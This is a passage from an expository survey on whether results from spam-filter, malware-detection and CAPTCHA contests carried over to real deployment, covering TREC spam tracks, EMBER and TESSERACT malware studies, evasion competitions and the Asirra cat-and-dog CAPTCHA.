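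Most of that difference came from the threshold. If the Slovenian team had set its research filter to lose only 0.01% of good mail, the filter would have passed 9.89% of spam, nearly as much as Bogofilter. At a more moderate threshold, though, it passed about half as much spam as Bogofilter. DSPAM would have been almost useless to an operator who wanted to lose only one good message in a thousand, even though its logistic average looks respectable.

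### Public mail against private mail

The public collection was partly artificial. Its good mail came from employees of Enron, the failed energy company. US regulators had released these messages, from 2001 and 2002, during an investigation. Enron's mail contained little spam, so the organisers added about 50,000 spam messages from 2005, changing names, dates and headers to make them look as if Enron had received them. Filters could have used any trace of these changes to identify spam, so the organisers searched the filters' word lists for such traces and removed a handful, such as incorrect use of daylight saving time.

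The other three collections each held all or nearly all of one person's mail. Teams ran their filters on the public mail, then gave the software to the owners of the private mail to run. The public and private results differed no more than the private results differed from each other, although Cormack and Lynam had expected the public results to stand out from the private ones.

The rankings in Lynam's *Spam Filter Improvement Through Measurement* (2009) are good evidence that filters that rank high on a public test also tend to rank high on individual mailboxes. Lynam compared 46 filters that ran on both the public mail and three private collections. Of the ten best on the public mail, six, eight and seven were also in the top ten on the three private collections. By comparison, any two private collections had only five to seven of their top ten in common. Four of the leading filters came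 from the Slovenian team, so the agreement rests on fewer independent designs than it seems to.

A user could have relied on the public ranking to choose a filter, but error rates carried over much less well to private mail. The Slovenian filter's area above the curve was 0.019% on the public mail but between 0.069% and 0.285% on the private mail. Bogofilter let through 10.5% of the public spam, and 6.5%, 18.4% and 73.0% of the spam in the three private collections. The last collection had only 775 spam messages among 7,006, so the filter probably had too little spam to learn from.

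### Slower and less reliable users

The 2005 test assumed an ideal user who corrected every mistake immediately. In 2006 the organisers added a task with delayed feedback, in which a filter typically had to classify 500 to 1,000 more messages before it received the label of an earlier one. Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, reports that the delay usually made results worse. For OSBF-Lua, a free filter that learns from pairs of nearby words and was arguably the best that year, the area above the ROC curve rose from 0.054% to 0.167% on the English public mail.

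The organizers also added an active learning task, which imitated a newly installed filter. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* reports that each filter received the first 90% of a collection without labels, could request labels for 100, 200, 400 or more messages, and then had to classify the rest. A team from Humboldt University in Berlin requested labels for the messages that were hardest for its filter to classify. This worked very well with only a few requests, but less well with many.

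The 2006 track reused two of the private mailboxes with new mail, which allowed a rough check on whether spammers had found ways to evade the filters. The best result improved from 0.045% to 0.036% on one mailbox and from 0.231% to 0.130% on the other. Cormack concluded that spammers had not defeated content-based filters.

The 2007 public collection contained all 75,419 messages that one server received over three months. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, by Cormack and Lynam, describes a version in which feedback stopped after the first 10,000 messages. Active learning also became more realistic. A filter had a fixed allowance of label requests and had to decide whether to use one as each message arrived (TREC, 2007). The filter in Sculley and Wachman's *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track* performed nearly as well as one with full feedback.

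The labels in all these tasks were almost always right. Real users make mistakes, and Sculley and Cormack (2008) found that such mistakes could make even recent TREC winners fail. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, trained 17 filters on labels that volunteers had given to the 2005 public mail. The volunteers disagreed with the organisers on 6.9% of messages. Sculley and Wachman's filter came last, with an error rate of 6.0% when scored against the organisers' labels. A version adjusted to follow individual labels less closely came first, with 1.8%. A team that tuned its filter only for the contest's clean labels would have had no reason to make that change.

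### The live challenge of 2008

The Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS) extended the method in 2008, when its organisers sent a live stream of mail to the entrants' filters for 72 hours over ordinary mail protocols. Filters could use blacklists and any other outside help. The organisers later replayed the same messages in the laboratory and also tested filters on mail that a large service provider had delivered to its customers.

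Lynam reports that OSBF-Lua won the live contest with an area above the curve of 0.0127%. The winning version came from TREC 2006, and two more of the top five filters had taken part in earlier TREC tracks. Success in the replayed test therefore carried over to a live one, even against competitors that could use information about senders. That success also led to some adoption, as the rival filter CRM114 had made OSBF-Lua's method its default, according to the blog post *OSBF-Lua is still the best spam filter in the world* (2008).

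On the service provider's mail, however, the best result was 5.67%, more than 400 times the live figure. Much of this error came from mistakes by the customers who labelled the mail. When Cormack and Kołcz combined the classifications of several filters to produce cleaner labels, the measured error of the leading filters fell from about 5.5% to about 1.5%. The combined labels may hide mistakes that all the filters share, so the true error could be higher.

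The remaining error is still more than 100 times higher than on the live stream. Lynam describes the live mail as coming from "traps", accounts set up to collect spam or good mail, which may have made spam easier to separate from good mail. The provider's mail also belonged to many people who wanted to receive different things. The reassuring result from 2005 was for carefully labeled individual mailboxes, and it probably doesn't extend to a provider that runs one filter for everybody.

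Results could also fail to carry over from one contest to another. A 2006 data-mining contest had suggested that filters could learn well from unlabelled mail. But *Semi-supervised spam filtering* (2008) reports that, on TREC data, filters using such methods did worse than ones that ignored the unlabelled mail.

### Filters at work

Learned filters were in use before the track began. *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter* (Blosser and Josephsen, 2004) describes using Bogofilter from April 2003 at VHA, an alliance of US hospitals with more than 2,000 mail accounts. The company had first tried comparing messages with a shared database of known spam, which blocked 30% of incoming mail, but users noticed no improvement. For Bogofilter, the administrators sorted several days of mail by hand and built a single word list for the whole company. They estimated that Bogofilter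 blocked 98–99% of spam, and they removed every other spam filter.

Users reported only two lost business messages in more than a year, but the true number may have been higher. The company received about 1.3 million messages a month, of which roughly 400,000 were good mail. If Bogofilter had lost good mail at the same rate as on the public TREC collection, about three in 39,399, the company would have lost around 30 good messages a month. The administrators may have trained the filter better, but users may also not have noticed mail that never arrived. Cormack warns that a lack of complaints is not enough to show that a filter was right.

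Independent tests of commercial products avoid this problem because the testers know which messages they sent. Lynam cites a *Network World* test that ran two weeks of one server's mail through 41 commercial filters, which were allowed to use blacklists. The most accurate product lost 0.12% of good mail and let through 1% of spam. The Slovenian filter had similar error rates at TREC using only message content, though on different mail.

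Virus Bulletin, a security publication that also tests products, has run live comparisons of spam filters since 2009. Grooten (2009) announced the first in *Anti-spam comparative review May 2009*. By the 2010s most products did very well. Virus Bulletin's *Kaspersky Linux Mail Security VBSpam Test Results Summary* covers ten tests of one product between March 2013 and September 2014. The product caught between 99.39% and 99.92% of spam. It wrongly blocked no legitimate messages in six of the tests and at most four in each of the others. But in *VBSpam comparative review November 2014*, Grooten (2014) reported that although 14 of 15 full products earned the VBSpam award, performance was worse than in recent tests on most measures.

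Large mail services report similarly low error rates. In 2015 Google said that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox and that under 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. The first figure depends on how much wanted mail people receive as well as how much spam gets through, so it is not a miss rate.

### How much the contests explain

Besides message content, these services rely on the sender's reputation, users' spam reports, and authentication, which checks that a message really comes from the domain it names. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail, make unsubscribing easy and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Under such rules, a service can block a message before any filter analyzes its wording.

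TREC couldn't measure the value of these methods because it barred filters from using the network. In 2005, Cormack and Lynam called the methods' effectiveness an open question. Some early evidence suggested that information about senders was useful but not sufficient. Virus Bulletin's *MIT Spam Conference 2007* (2007) describes a system that checked only for forged details in a message's header and delivery information. It caught 91.7% of spam and wrongly flagged 0.87% of good mail, which was worse than the better content filters at TREC.

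The contests therefore deserve some credit for better content filters, their clearest contribution, but not for inventing content filtering and probably not for most of the success of today's mail services. On the 2005 public mail, Bogofilter had an area above the curve of 0.048%. Lynam lists later single filters at 0.008% and 0.009%, and a combination of 53 filters at 0.007%. Researchers had the labels by then and could tune to them, so some of that gain may not have carried over. Running 53 filters is also impractical for a mail server, though Lynam found that a handful gave most of the benefit.

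The main gap in the evidence is how well filters worked in use. Lynam proposed measuring this by randomly assigning filters to users, as in a medical trial, but warned that it would take far more time and money than laboratory tests. A large mail service could run such a trial easily, since it already controls the filter and sees what users report.

### After the track

The track ended after 2007, most likely because the best filters made so few mistakes on public mail that labelling errors could obscure the differences between them. Private mail was still a harder test, but each new collection needed volunteers to label their mail and run other people's software, a burden that Cormack and Lynam had already listed as a problem in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Spam Track* (2005). Cormack moved on to web spam. In *Efficient and effective spam filtering and re-ranking for large web datasets* (2011),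 Cormack, Smucker and Clarke applied a simple content filter to a collection of a billion web pages.

Virus Bulletin has continued its tests. In September 2025, *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2025) reported that products continued to perform well overall. In the June 2026 test, Răileanu and Luca (2026) found threats increasingly hidden behind ordinary business workflows. They published results for ten full products and one free one, but the sellers of the other half of the products chose to keep their results private. Sellers with poor results have an obvious reason to do this, so the published scores probably make the market look better than it is.

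Language models threaten the part of filtering that TREC studied. A filter that learns from words works best when new spam resembles old spam, and a model can easily reword every copy and remove the clumsy phrases that used to help filters identify spam. Barracuda, an email security company, estimated in 2025 that about half of the spam it detected was machine-written. Because the estimate excludes spam that Barracuda missed, it doesn't show whether machine-written spam gets through more often. Rewording also doesn't improve a sender's reputation, and a message from an unknown domain can look suspicious however well it reads. Replaying old mail, even with perfect labels, would not measure how well a filter handles a spammer who rewrites each message until it gets through.

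## Malware detection: public data sets, ageing models and evasion contests

Malware authors have long altered the same program repeatedly so that every copy looks like a new file. Ronen, Radu and colleagues (2018) report in *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge* that Microsoft's protection software ran on more than 600 million computers and produced tens of millions of items a day to analyse as possible malware. People can't inspect that many, so antivirus companies use machine learning to sort them, and academic researchers work on the same problem with data the companies have released.

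Most machine-learning research on malware detection has had no organiser. A team trains a detector on part of a public data set, tests it on another part and compares its score with those in earlier papers. Nobody keeps the test answers secret or limits the number of attempts. Published scores have been close to perfect for a decade, yet the same kinds of detector have missed most of the malware in other collections from the same years and on customers' computers.

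### The shared collections

Microsoft's 2015 contest did have an organiser and hidden answers. It ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and used malicious Windows files from nine families (groups of variants that behave in the same way). Microsoft removed the header from each file so that it couldn't run. Entrants received 10,868 files with the family named and 10,873 without, and had to give a probability for each family. *DAEMON* (2020), a paper on a later classifier tested on the same files, reports that the contest used log loss, the measure that later ranked entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) puts the winning score at 0.0028, which corresponds to giving the right family a probability of about 99.7%. Giving all nine families equal probabilities would have scored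 2.2.

The contest included no harmless files, so it did not test whether entries could tell if a file was malicious, as an antivirus product must, and it could not measure their false-alarm rates. It did give researchers a common set of files, and by 2018 more than 50 papers and theses had cited it. The website was still scoring late entries in 2020, so later researchers could have tuned their models to the hidden answers.

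EMBER, which the security company Endgame released in 2018, added the harmless files. Endgame wanted it to do for malware research what shared photo collections had done for image recognition. EMBER includes 2,381 numbers describing each program, but not the program itself. The numbers represent features such as the sizes of the program's parts, the Windows functions it uses and statistics about its bytes and text. Software can extract these features without running the program, an approach known as static analysis.

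Harmless programs are hard to share because most are copyrighted. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) reports that its team, which includes EMBER's original authors, still cannot legally provide them. Anyone who downloads malware could run it, so the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs disarmed the malicious programs in their SOREL-20M collection before releasing them. Even so, *Binary-30K* (2025) notes that most studies of SOREL-20M use its features instead of the raw files.

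| Collection | Files | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2015 | More than 20,000 malicious Windows files | Log loss of 0.0028 |
| EMBER, 2018 | 1.1 million Windows files, 300,000 of them unlabelled | 92.9% of malware detected at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
| SOREL-20M, 2020 | About 20 million Windows files from 2017–2019 | More than 90% detected at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
| EMBER2024 | 3.2 million Windows, Android, Linux and PDF files from 2023–2024 | 94.5% detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |

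The last three results come from baseline models supplied with the data sets. All three used LightGBM, free software that builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. On EMBER, the LightGBM model did slightly better than a neural network that read the raw bytes. Automatically tuned neural networks later raised the detection rate, at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, to 95.6% on EMBER and 96.5% on SOREL-20M.

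Such high scores may partly reflect easy tests. *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?* (Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues, 2025) found that very simple models did about as well as deep learning on several malware data sets. One of these models, One-Rule, uses only one feature. If one feature is enough to separate malware from harmless programs, that feature may be a shortcut, like the silences in the ASVspoof recordings.

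The labels come from antivirus products. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues used VirusTotal, a website that scans each uploaded file with about 70 antivirus products. They looked up every file within a day of its first appearance and again at least 90 days later, because products often recognise new malware only after an update. They labelled a file malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded the rest.

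This is a sensible way to label millions of files, but a model trained on the labels learns to reproduce the verdicts of existing products, and malware that every product still misses counts as harmless. The test also leaves out doubtful files, which an antivirus company would have to classify.

### TESSERACT and the ageing of detectors

Concept drift is change over time in the data a system receives, which makes a trained model less accurate. It is severe in malware detection because malware writers create new families and alter old ones. A random split between training and test data hides the problem. If a family appears in both parts, the detector has been trained on files closely related to those in the test, including some written later than the test files.

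Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters for Android apps, where published F1 scores had reached 0.99. F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are right, with the detection rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

They proposed three rules for a realistic test:

- Every file in the training data must be older than every file in the test data.
- In each test period, the harmless and malicious files must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can tell old apps from new ones, for example by the version of Android they were written for, and appear to recognise malware.
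- The share of malware in the test must match its share in use. Estimates for Android ranged from about 6% to 19%, and the researchers chose 10%.

They then retested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. In each row of the table, the share of malware is the same in the training and test data.

| Test | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
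| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 came from a random split in which 86% of the apps were malware. Correcting the share of malware lowered its F1 from 0.97 to 0.83, and putting the data in time order lowered it to 0.32.

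When 90% of the test apps were malware, both detectors seemed to age very well, but that result reflects how F1 is calculated more than how well the detectors worked. If 90% of the apps are malicious, a program that flags every app has a precision of 0.9, a detection rate of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. If 10% are malicious, the same program has an F1 of 0.18. A detector that has stopped working can therefore score high on a test made up mostly of malware.

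To compare detectors over time, the researchers introduced a measure called area under time, or AUT. They calculate the F1 for each month of the test, take the average of each pair of neighbouring months, and average the results. With N months and a score f(k) in month k, the formula is

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Suppose a detector's F1 over four months is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the AUT is 0.6.

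A detector that scored 0.6 every month would have the same AUT, but an operator might well prefer the one that starts at 0.9 and retrain it after a month. In the study, a neural network using DREBIN's features had an AUT of 0.64 over 24 months, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN, but DREBIN did better for the first few months. Which detector is better therefore depends on how often the operator can retrain it.

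Android may be an unusually hard case. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) studied 259,230 Android apps over five years and found less drift in additional case studies of Windows programs and PDF files. Joyce and colleagues' results for EMBER2024 also suggest this. Their detector, trained on 52 weeks of files, still separated malware from harmless files very well over the following 12 weeks. But that is a short time, and most of the malware in the test belonged to families that were also in the training data.

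Many papers cite the rules, but fewer apply all of them. McFadden, Kan and colleagues, in *Impact of “TESSERACT”*, count 415 citations of the original paper by September 2024. They list 27 papers that corrected both the time order and the share of malware, and another 51 that corrected one of the two. Many of the remaining citations come from surveys and theses, so the comparison somewhat understates uptake.

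### Careful tests that disagree

Two tests can both follow the rules and still disagree. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two Android collections that follow the rules, APIGraph and Transcendent. For each pair of consecutive years from 2014 to 2018, they trained five detectors on apps from the first year and tested them on apps from the second. The table gives the average AUT.

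| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| HCC | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| DREBIN | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Every detector scored at least 0.16 lower on Transcendent, although both collections contained apps from the same years. The same three detectors were still clearly ahead of the other two on both collections. A researcher could have used either collection to choose a good detector, but not to predict its accuracy.

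Even the ranking of the detectors depended on which years were used. On the Transcendent data set, MalScan scored 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018, ahead of DREBIN's 0.80. For the three earlier pairs of years, MalScan scored between 0.42 and 0.53, while DREBIN scored between 0.63 and 0.75. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck". A paper that reported only the last pair of years would have recommended the wrong detector, even if it followed all of TESSERACT's rules.

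The source of the apps made an even bigger difference. When the researchers trained and tested HCC on apps from Google Play, its F1 was 0.81. When they tested the same kind of model on apps from other markets, it was 0.26. They then built a collection in which the harmless apps and the malware came from different groups of markets, and the F1 rose to 0.94. It fell to 0.08 when they swapped the two sources in the test data, because the detector had learned where apps came from. APIGraph has a similar weakness, since nearly all its harmless apps are from Google Play and most of its malware is from VirusShare, an archive of malicious files.

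The number of antivirus products that must agree before a file counts as malware also affects the score, presumably because malware that many products already recognise is easier for a new detector to catch. The threshold was 15 for APIGraph and four for Transcendent. Even a threshold of four excludes more than 56% of the apps that at least one product flags in AndroZoo, the public archive that researchers commonly use. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of two, HCC's AUT over the last 18 months of the test fell from 0.84 to 0.68.

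The dates attached to apps and the size of the collection can also distort results. An app's creation date can be years earlier than its appearance in a market, and attackers can change it. Chow and colleagues found that 95% of the Android data sets they surveyed broke at least three of their recommendations. Some of those recommendations are new, so earlier researchers could hardly have followed them, but the figure suggests that few published Android scores are safe to compare.

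Windows detectors can do just as badly on unfamiliar collections. Vieira and colleagues trained LightGBM on EMBER together with BODMAS, a collection of about 134,000 files from 2019 and 2020. They then tested it on four other collections, using the same kinds of features.

| Test data | Detected at a 1% false-alarm rate | Detected at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back files from EMBER and BODMAS | 97.5% | 91.3% |
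| TRITIUM, malware found in use in 2022 | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO, malware made with security testers' tools | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M, files from 2017–2019 | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| ERMDS, deliberately disguised files from 2022 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Differences in how the companies gathered their files, or in how researchers processed them, are more likely than age to explain these results. The detector worked well on TRITIUM, which is newer than its training data, and badly on SOREL-20M, which comes from roughly the same period as EMBER. SOREL-20M's own model had detected more than 90% of the data set's malware at the same false-alarm rate, so those files are not especially hard for a detector trained on similar ones.

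LightGBM's detection rate on SOREL-20M fell from 14.8% to 0.2% when Vieira and colleagues made the training data more varied by including the disguised files. A different tree-based method, which was not the best on the home test, detected 30.1% of SOREL-20M's malware when trained without the disguised files. An antivirus company that chose its model from the first row of the table could not have foreseen these results.

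### In the laboratory and on customers' computers

An antivirus product can also run a program and watch what it does. Researchers normally do this in a sandbox, an isolated computer where malware can do no harm, and record actions such as opening files or starting other programs. A product on a customer's computer has to judge a program by its behaviour there, because sending every program to a sandbox first would take too long.

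*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two settings. An antivirus company had recorded about a million runs of some 26,000 programs on customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries during the first half of 2018. The company's earlier checks on these programs had been inconclusive, and the malicious ones had caused real infections. The researchers collected sandbox recordings from the same period and tested three published types of detector. These are the best results at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

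| Training recordings | Test recordings | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | About 95% |
| Sandbox | Customers' computers | About 17% |
| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | About 49% |

This is the closest the malware research comes to directly testing whether a score carries over to deployment, and here it didn't. The figures for customers' computers probably overstate performance slightly, because the researchers used the test data to choose between versions of a model. They had only about 400 malicious programs, too few to set some aside for that choice. The data also come from one company and are now eight years old, so they can't give the error rate of a current product.

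Much of the gap came from the kind of malware that reaches a behaviour detector. Products stop familiar malware earlier, with checks that need less computation, so the detector has to deal with what is left. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of programs in the sandbox test to resemble this remainder, detection fell from 95% to about 60%. Many earlier studies had avoided such programs by discarding files on which antivirus products disagreed. In the customers' data, 27.7% of the test programs were borderline, flagged by at least one product but fewer than 20.

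Detectors trained on sandbox recordings also learned to treat very short recordings as a sign of malware, because some malware stops before doing anything harmful when it detects a sandbox. That sign is missing on a customer's computer, where the malware keeps running. A program's behaviour also varied much more between customers' computers than between sandboxes, so a detector could classify the same program differently on different computers.

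The researchers tried to make the detectors rely on behaviour that stays the same from one computer to another. Together with other changes to training, this raised detection from 17% to 22% for detectors trained in a sandbox, and from 49% to 52% for those trained on customers' recordings. The test included so few malicious programs that the second gain could easily be due to chance. Training on customers' recordings improved detection much more than the better methods did, but usually only antivirus companies can collect such recordings.

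### Contests with attackers

Entrants in the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which ran from 2019 to 2022, played the attackers. In 2019 the organisers supplied 50 malicious Windows files and three detectors, including the LightGBM model released with EMBER. Entrants had to alter each file so that the detectors judged it harmless but it still worked as malware. A team from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil succeeded in all 150 pairings of file and detector. The LightGBM model's nearly perfect score on the EMBER data set therefore did not carry over to files altered to evade it.

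The entrants, however, had their own copies of the detectors, which a criminal attacking a commercial product normally lacks. The Brazilian team also checked its files against commercial antivirus engines and reported that the engines detected the altered files less often than the originals. This is some evidence that the attacks carried over to commercial file scanners, but it doesn't show that the malware would have got past a complete product that also monitors how programs behave.

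Later editions also let teams enter detectors for others to attack. Joyce and colleagues say such contests engaged security practitioners, but that much of the resulting work remains unpublished. As a result, the contests have influenced later research less than their results might suggest. They also don't show how often criminals, who mostly use simpler tactics, put this much effort into evading detection.

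EMBER2024 contains better evidence about real evasion. Joyce and colleagues set aside a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files, none made for a contest, that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal detected at first. To test the LightGBM model, the researchers mixed these files with 303,000 harmless ones and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged across detection rates. The model scored 0.57, compared with 0.997 on the ordinary test set.

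Those two scores exaggerate the difference, because malware made up half of the ordinary test but only 2% of the challenge test, and rarer malware lowers precision. For a fairer comparison, the researchers ran a third test that mixed the same harmless files with 2,709 malicious ones from families absent from the training data. Malware was even rarer in this test, at 0.9%, yet the model scored 0.90. Malware that had got past every product was therefore much harder for a new model to detect than malware from unfamiliar families.

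Recent Android contests at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, have covered evasion and ageing. The contest run by ELSA, a European research network, had three tracks. Two tested detectors against apps altered to avoid detection, one by changing only the features the detector reads and the other by changing the app itself. The third tested detectors on apps newer than their training data, and McFadden and colleagues report that this track uses the TESSERACT software. A team can no longer do well in that track by training its detector on later relatives of the test malware, though the score still depends on which apps and years the organisers choose.

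### Inside a commercial product

Antivirus companies keep the details of their products private, so it is hard to tell what they took from this research. Companies and universities have close links, but the companies have often been the ones supplying ideas and data. Microsoft, Endgame and Sophos supplied the main data sets, and staff from CrowdStrike and Cisco helped to build EMBER2024. About 18% of a sample of papers citing EMBER came from industry. Ten companies and several industrial laboratories, including those of Samsung and Visa, asked for the TESSERACT software before its public release, but this doesn't show that they used it.

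Companies have probably adopted tree-based models, which run quickly on ordinary computers. Vieira and colleagues consider these models suitable for running on the machines they protect, as long as the developer checks how disguised files affect them. Tegegn and Rubin (2026) argue that trained classifiers in general remain valuable on Android despite large language models, because they cost less and handle more apps. These are researchers' judgements about what would suit a product, which are weaker evidence of adoption than a company's own description of what it runs.

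Kaya and colleagues use public documents from Kaspersky, Palo Alto Networks and VMRay to describe how products typically combine detectors. A product first compares a file with lists and signatures of known malware, a check that is fast and rarely wrong. If the result is inconclusive, a static machine-learning model examines the file. If the answer is still unclear, the product lets the program run and monitors its behaviour, and can stop it and undo the damage.

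A chain of this kind can protect customers well even if its last detector looks poor. Suppose 1,000 malicious files arrive, signatures stop 90% of them, and a static model stops 70% of the rest. If the behaviour detector catches 49% of the remaining 30, about 15 get through, and the product has stopped 98.5% of the files. Independent tests can therefore find that products detect more than 99% of malware while Kaya and colleagues find a detection rate of 49% at the final stage, because the two figures cover different groups of files.

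False alarms build up along the chain too, as they do across identity checks, so each stage needs a false-alarm rate much lower than the 1% that many papers report. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%.

Companies also update their detectors continually, which most academic tests leave out. The TESSERACT software can simulate two common routines. The detector can set aside files that look unlike its training data for people to inspect, or people can label the most informative new files and the developer can retrain the model on them. In *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI*, Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) studied a Windows malware classifier that had begun to fail. They improved its performance by up to 60% by labelling as few as 64 new files and generating artificial examples similar to them.

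Setting files aside is less useful when the training data never matched the computers where the detector is used. Kaya and colleagues tried it on customers' computers with a detector trained on sandbox data. The detection rate on the remaining programs rose to 25.6%, but the detector had set aside 68% of the malware and 46% of the harmless programs. No company could afford to have people inspect nearly half of its customers' unresolved harmless programs. Retraining on recordings from those customers would help more, and a company that already collects them can retrain without waiting for a new public data set.

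## CAPTCHAs: contests whose progress defeated a deployed defence

Websites usually make visitors solve a CAPTCHA before they can open an account or post a comment. In a contest to solve these puzzles, a rising score means the defence is getting weaker. The CAPTCHA's inventors argued that this outcome would be welcome too.

### A win either way

The argument dates from 2003, when *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, borrowed a method from cryptography. Cryptographers usually can't prove that a code is unbreakable, so they show that breaking it would require solving a mathematical problem that experts agree is hard, such as finding the factors of a very large number. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced the mathematical problem with an unsolved AI problem, such as reading distorted words.

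Their definition requires that at least a share α of people pass the test with a probability above β, and that any program that passes with a probability above η provide a way to solve a hard AI problem. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that writing one would be difficult.

Until someone writes a program that passes a test meeting this definition, the website can use the test to tell people from bots. Once someone does, AI research gains a solution to a useful problem. The inventors expected researchers to solve most such problems eventually, but thought websites could cope by switching to new ones. An encrypted letter may have to stay secret for years, whereas a CAPTCHA only has to work at the moment a visitor answers it.

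A website can also widen any gap between people and programs by repeating the test. If the best program passes one time in ten, requiring two passes in a row reduces its chances to one in a hundred.

The inventors also ruled out secrecy as a defence. An attacker may know everything about the test except the random values used each time. A test that depends on a secret database doesn't qualify as a CAPTCHA, because anyone who obtained the database could pass without advancing AI.

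Programs were soon solving the distorted-word puzzles that Yahoo and others used. *Video CAPTCHAs*, a paper proposing an alternative, mentions reported success rates of up to 60% against the puzzle on Microsoft's Hotmail. Many of the attacks of the 2000s exploited simple properties of the images that the designers had overlooked, much as a fake-voice detector could score well by measuring silence. These attacks involved no progress in reading text, so the websites lost a defence and AI research gained very little. The founding argument had excluded this outcome by definition. General solvers, which worked on many websites' text puzzles without adjustment for each, came later and were closer to the advance the inventors had hoped for.

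### Asirra: from live service to contest

Asirra, a CAPTCHA from Microsoft's research division, asked visitors to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs. Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007) reported that people passed 99.6% of the time and took less than 30 seconds. They expected a program to have at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing unless machine vision improved dramatically. Blind guessing succeeds once in 2^12 (4,096) attempts, so they must have assumed extra safeguards as well as difficult pictures.

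Petfinder, a website that finds homes for animals, supplied Asirra with three million photographs that animal shelters had already sorted. Asirra arguably wasn't a CAPTCHA under the 2003 definition, since anyone with the sorted collection could have passed.

If a program classifies each photograph correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it passes the whole test with probability p^12.

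| Classifier | Right per photograph | Chance of passing 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 50% | 0.02% |
| Level that experts once thought hard to beat | 60% | 0.2% |
| Golle, 2008 | 82.7% | 10.2% |
| Contest leader, October 2013 | 96.7% | 66.9% |
| Contest winner, February 2014 | 98.9% | 87.6% |

The 60% figure comes from an informal poll of computer vision experts, according to a text by the contest's organisers reproduced on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. A year after Asirra's publication, Golle's *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* reported 82.7% accuracy with a classifier that used colour and texture. Golle put the chance of passing at 10.3%, which matches the table apart from rounding and is about 50 times the designers' estimate for such attacks. That chance is high enough for a bot that can retry freely. Golle still argued that, with suitable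 safeguards, Asirra could offer a good balance of security and convenience.

In September 2013, Kaggle launched a contest using Asirra's photographs and asked entrants, "Can you crack the CAPTCHA?" The prize was a $76 donation to an animal charity. *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs* (Lopez, 2013) reported that after about two weeks the leader had scored 96.7% and the next entry 85.7%. The gap raised questions about the leader's methods, and one Kaggle user hinted at cheating.

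The winning entry confirmed that a program could do it without cheating. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014), Pierre Sermanet reached 98.9% accuracy with OverFeat, a neural network library written during a PhD. The runner-up seems to have used another general image-recognition network, from Berkeley.

Progress carried over to deployment more clearly here than in any of the other contests, because the contest pictures came from the deployed test's own collection. An attacker on Asirra would have faced more photographs from the same source, whereas a bank's callers may not resemble the recordings in a speaker verification contest. Still, the 88% pass rate was calculated from results on stored photographs, not measured on the live service.

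Golle's safeguards would no longer have helped much, because a limit on failed attempts holds back a bot that fails nine times in ten but hardly affects one that passes seven times in eight. Repeating the test was no longer practical either. Asirra would have had to show about 208 photographs to reduce the winner's chances to 10% again. By the designers' own figures, a person could need almost nine minutes to sort them and would fail about 7% of the time.

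Asirra closed permanently on 6 October 2014, eight months after the contest ended. Clift (2014), in *gluster wiki*, quotes the notice on one software project's sign-up page. The notice asked visitors to tell the site's administrator to switch to a different CAPTCHA, and gave no reason for the closure. The timing suggests that the contest contributed, but Asirra may also have had few users. Čihař (2015), in *GSoC 2015*, reports that the sign-up page of another software project, phpMyAdmin, stopped working and nobody noticed for almost seven months.

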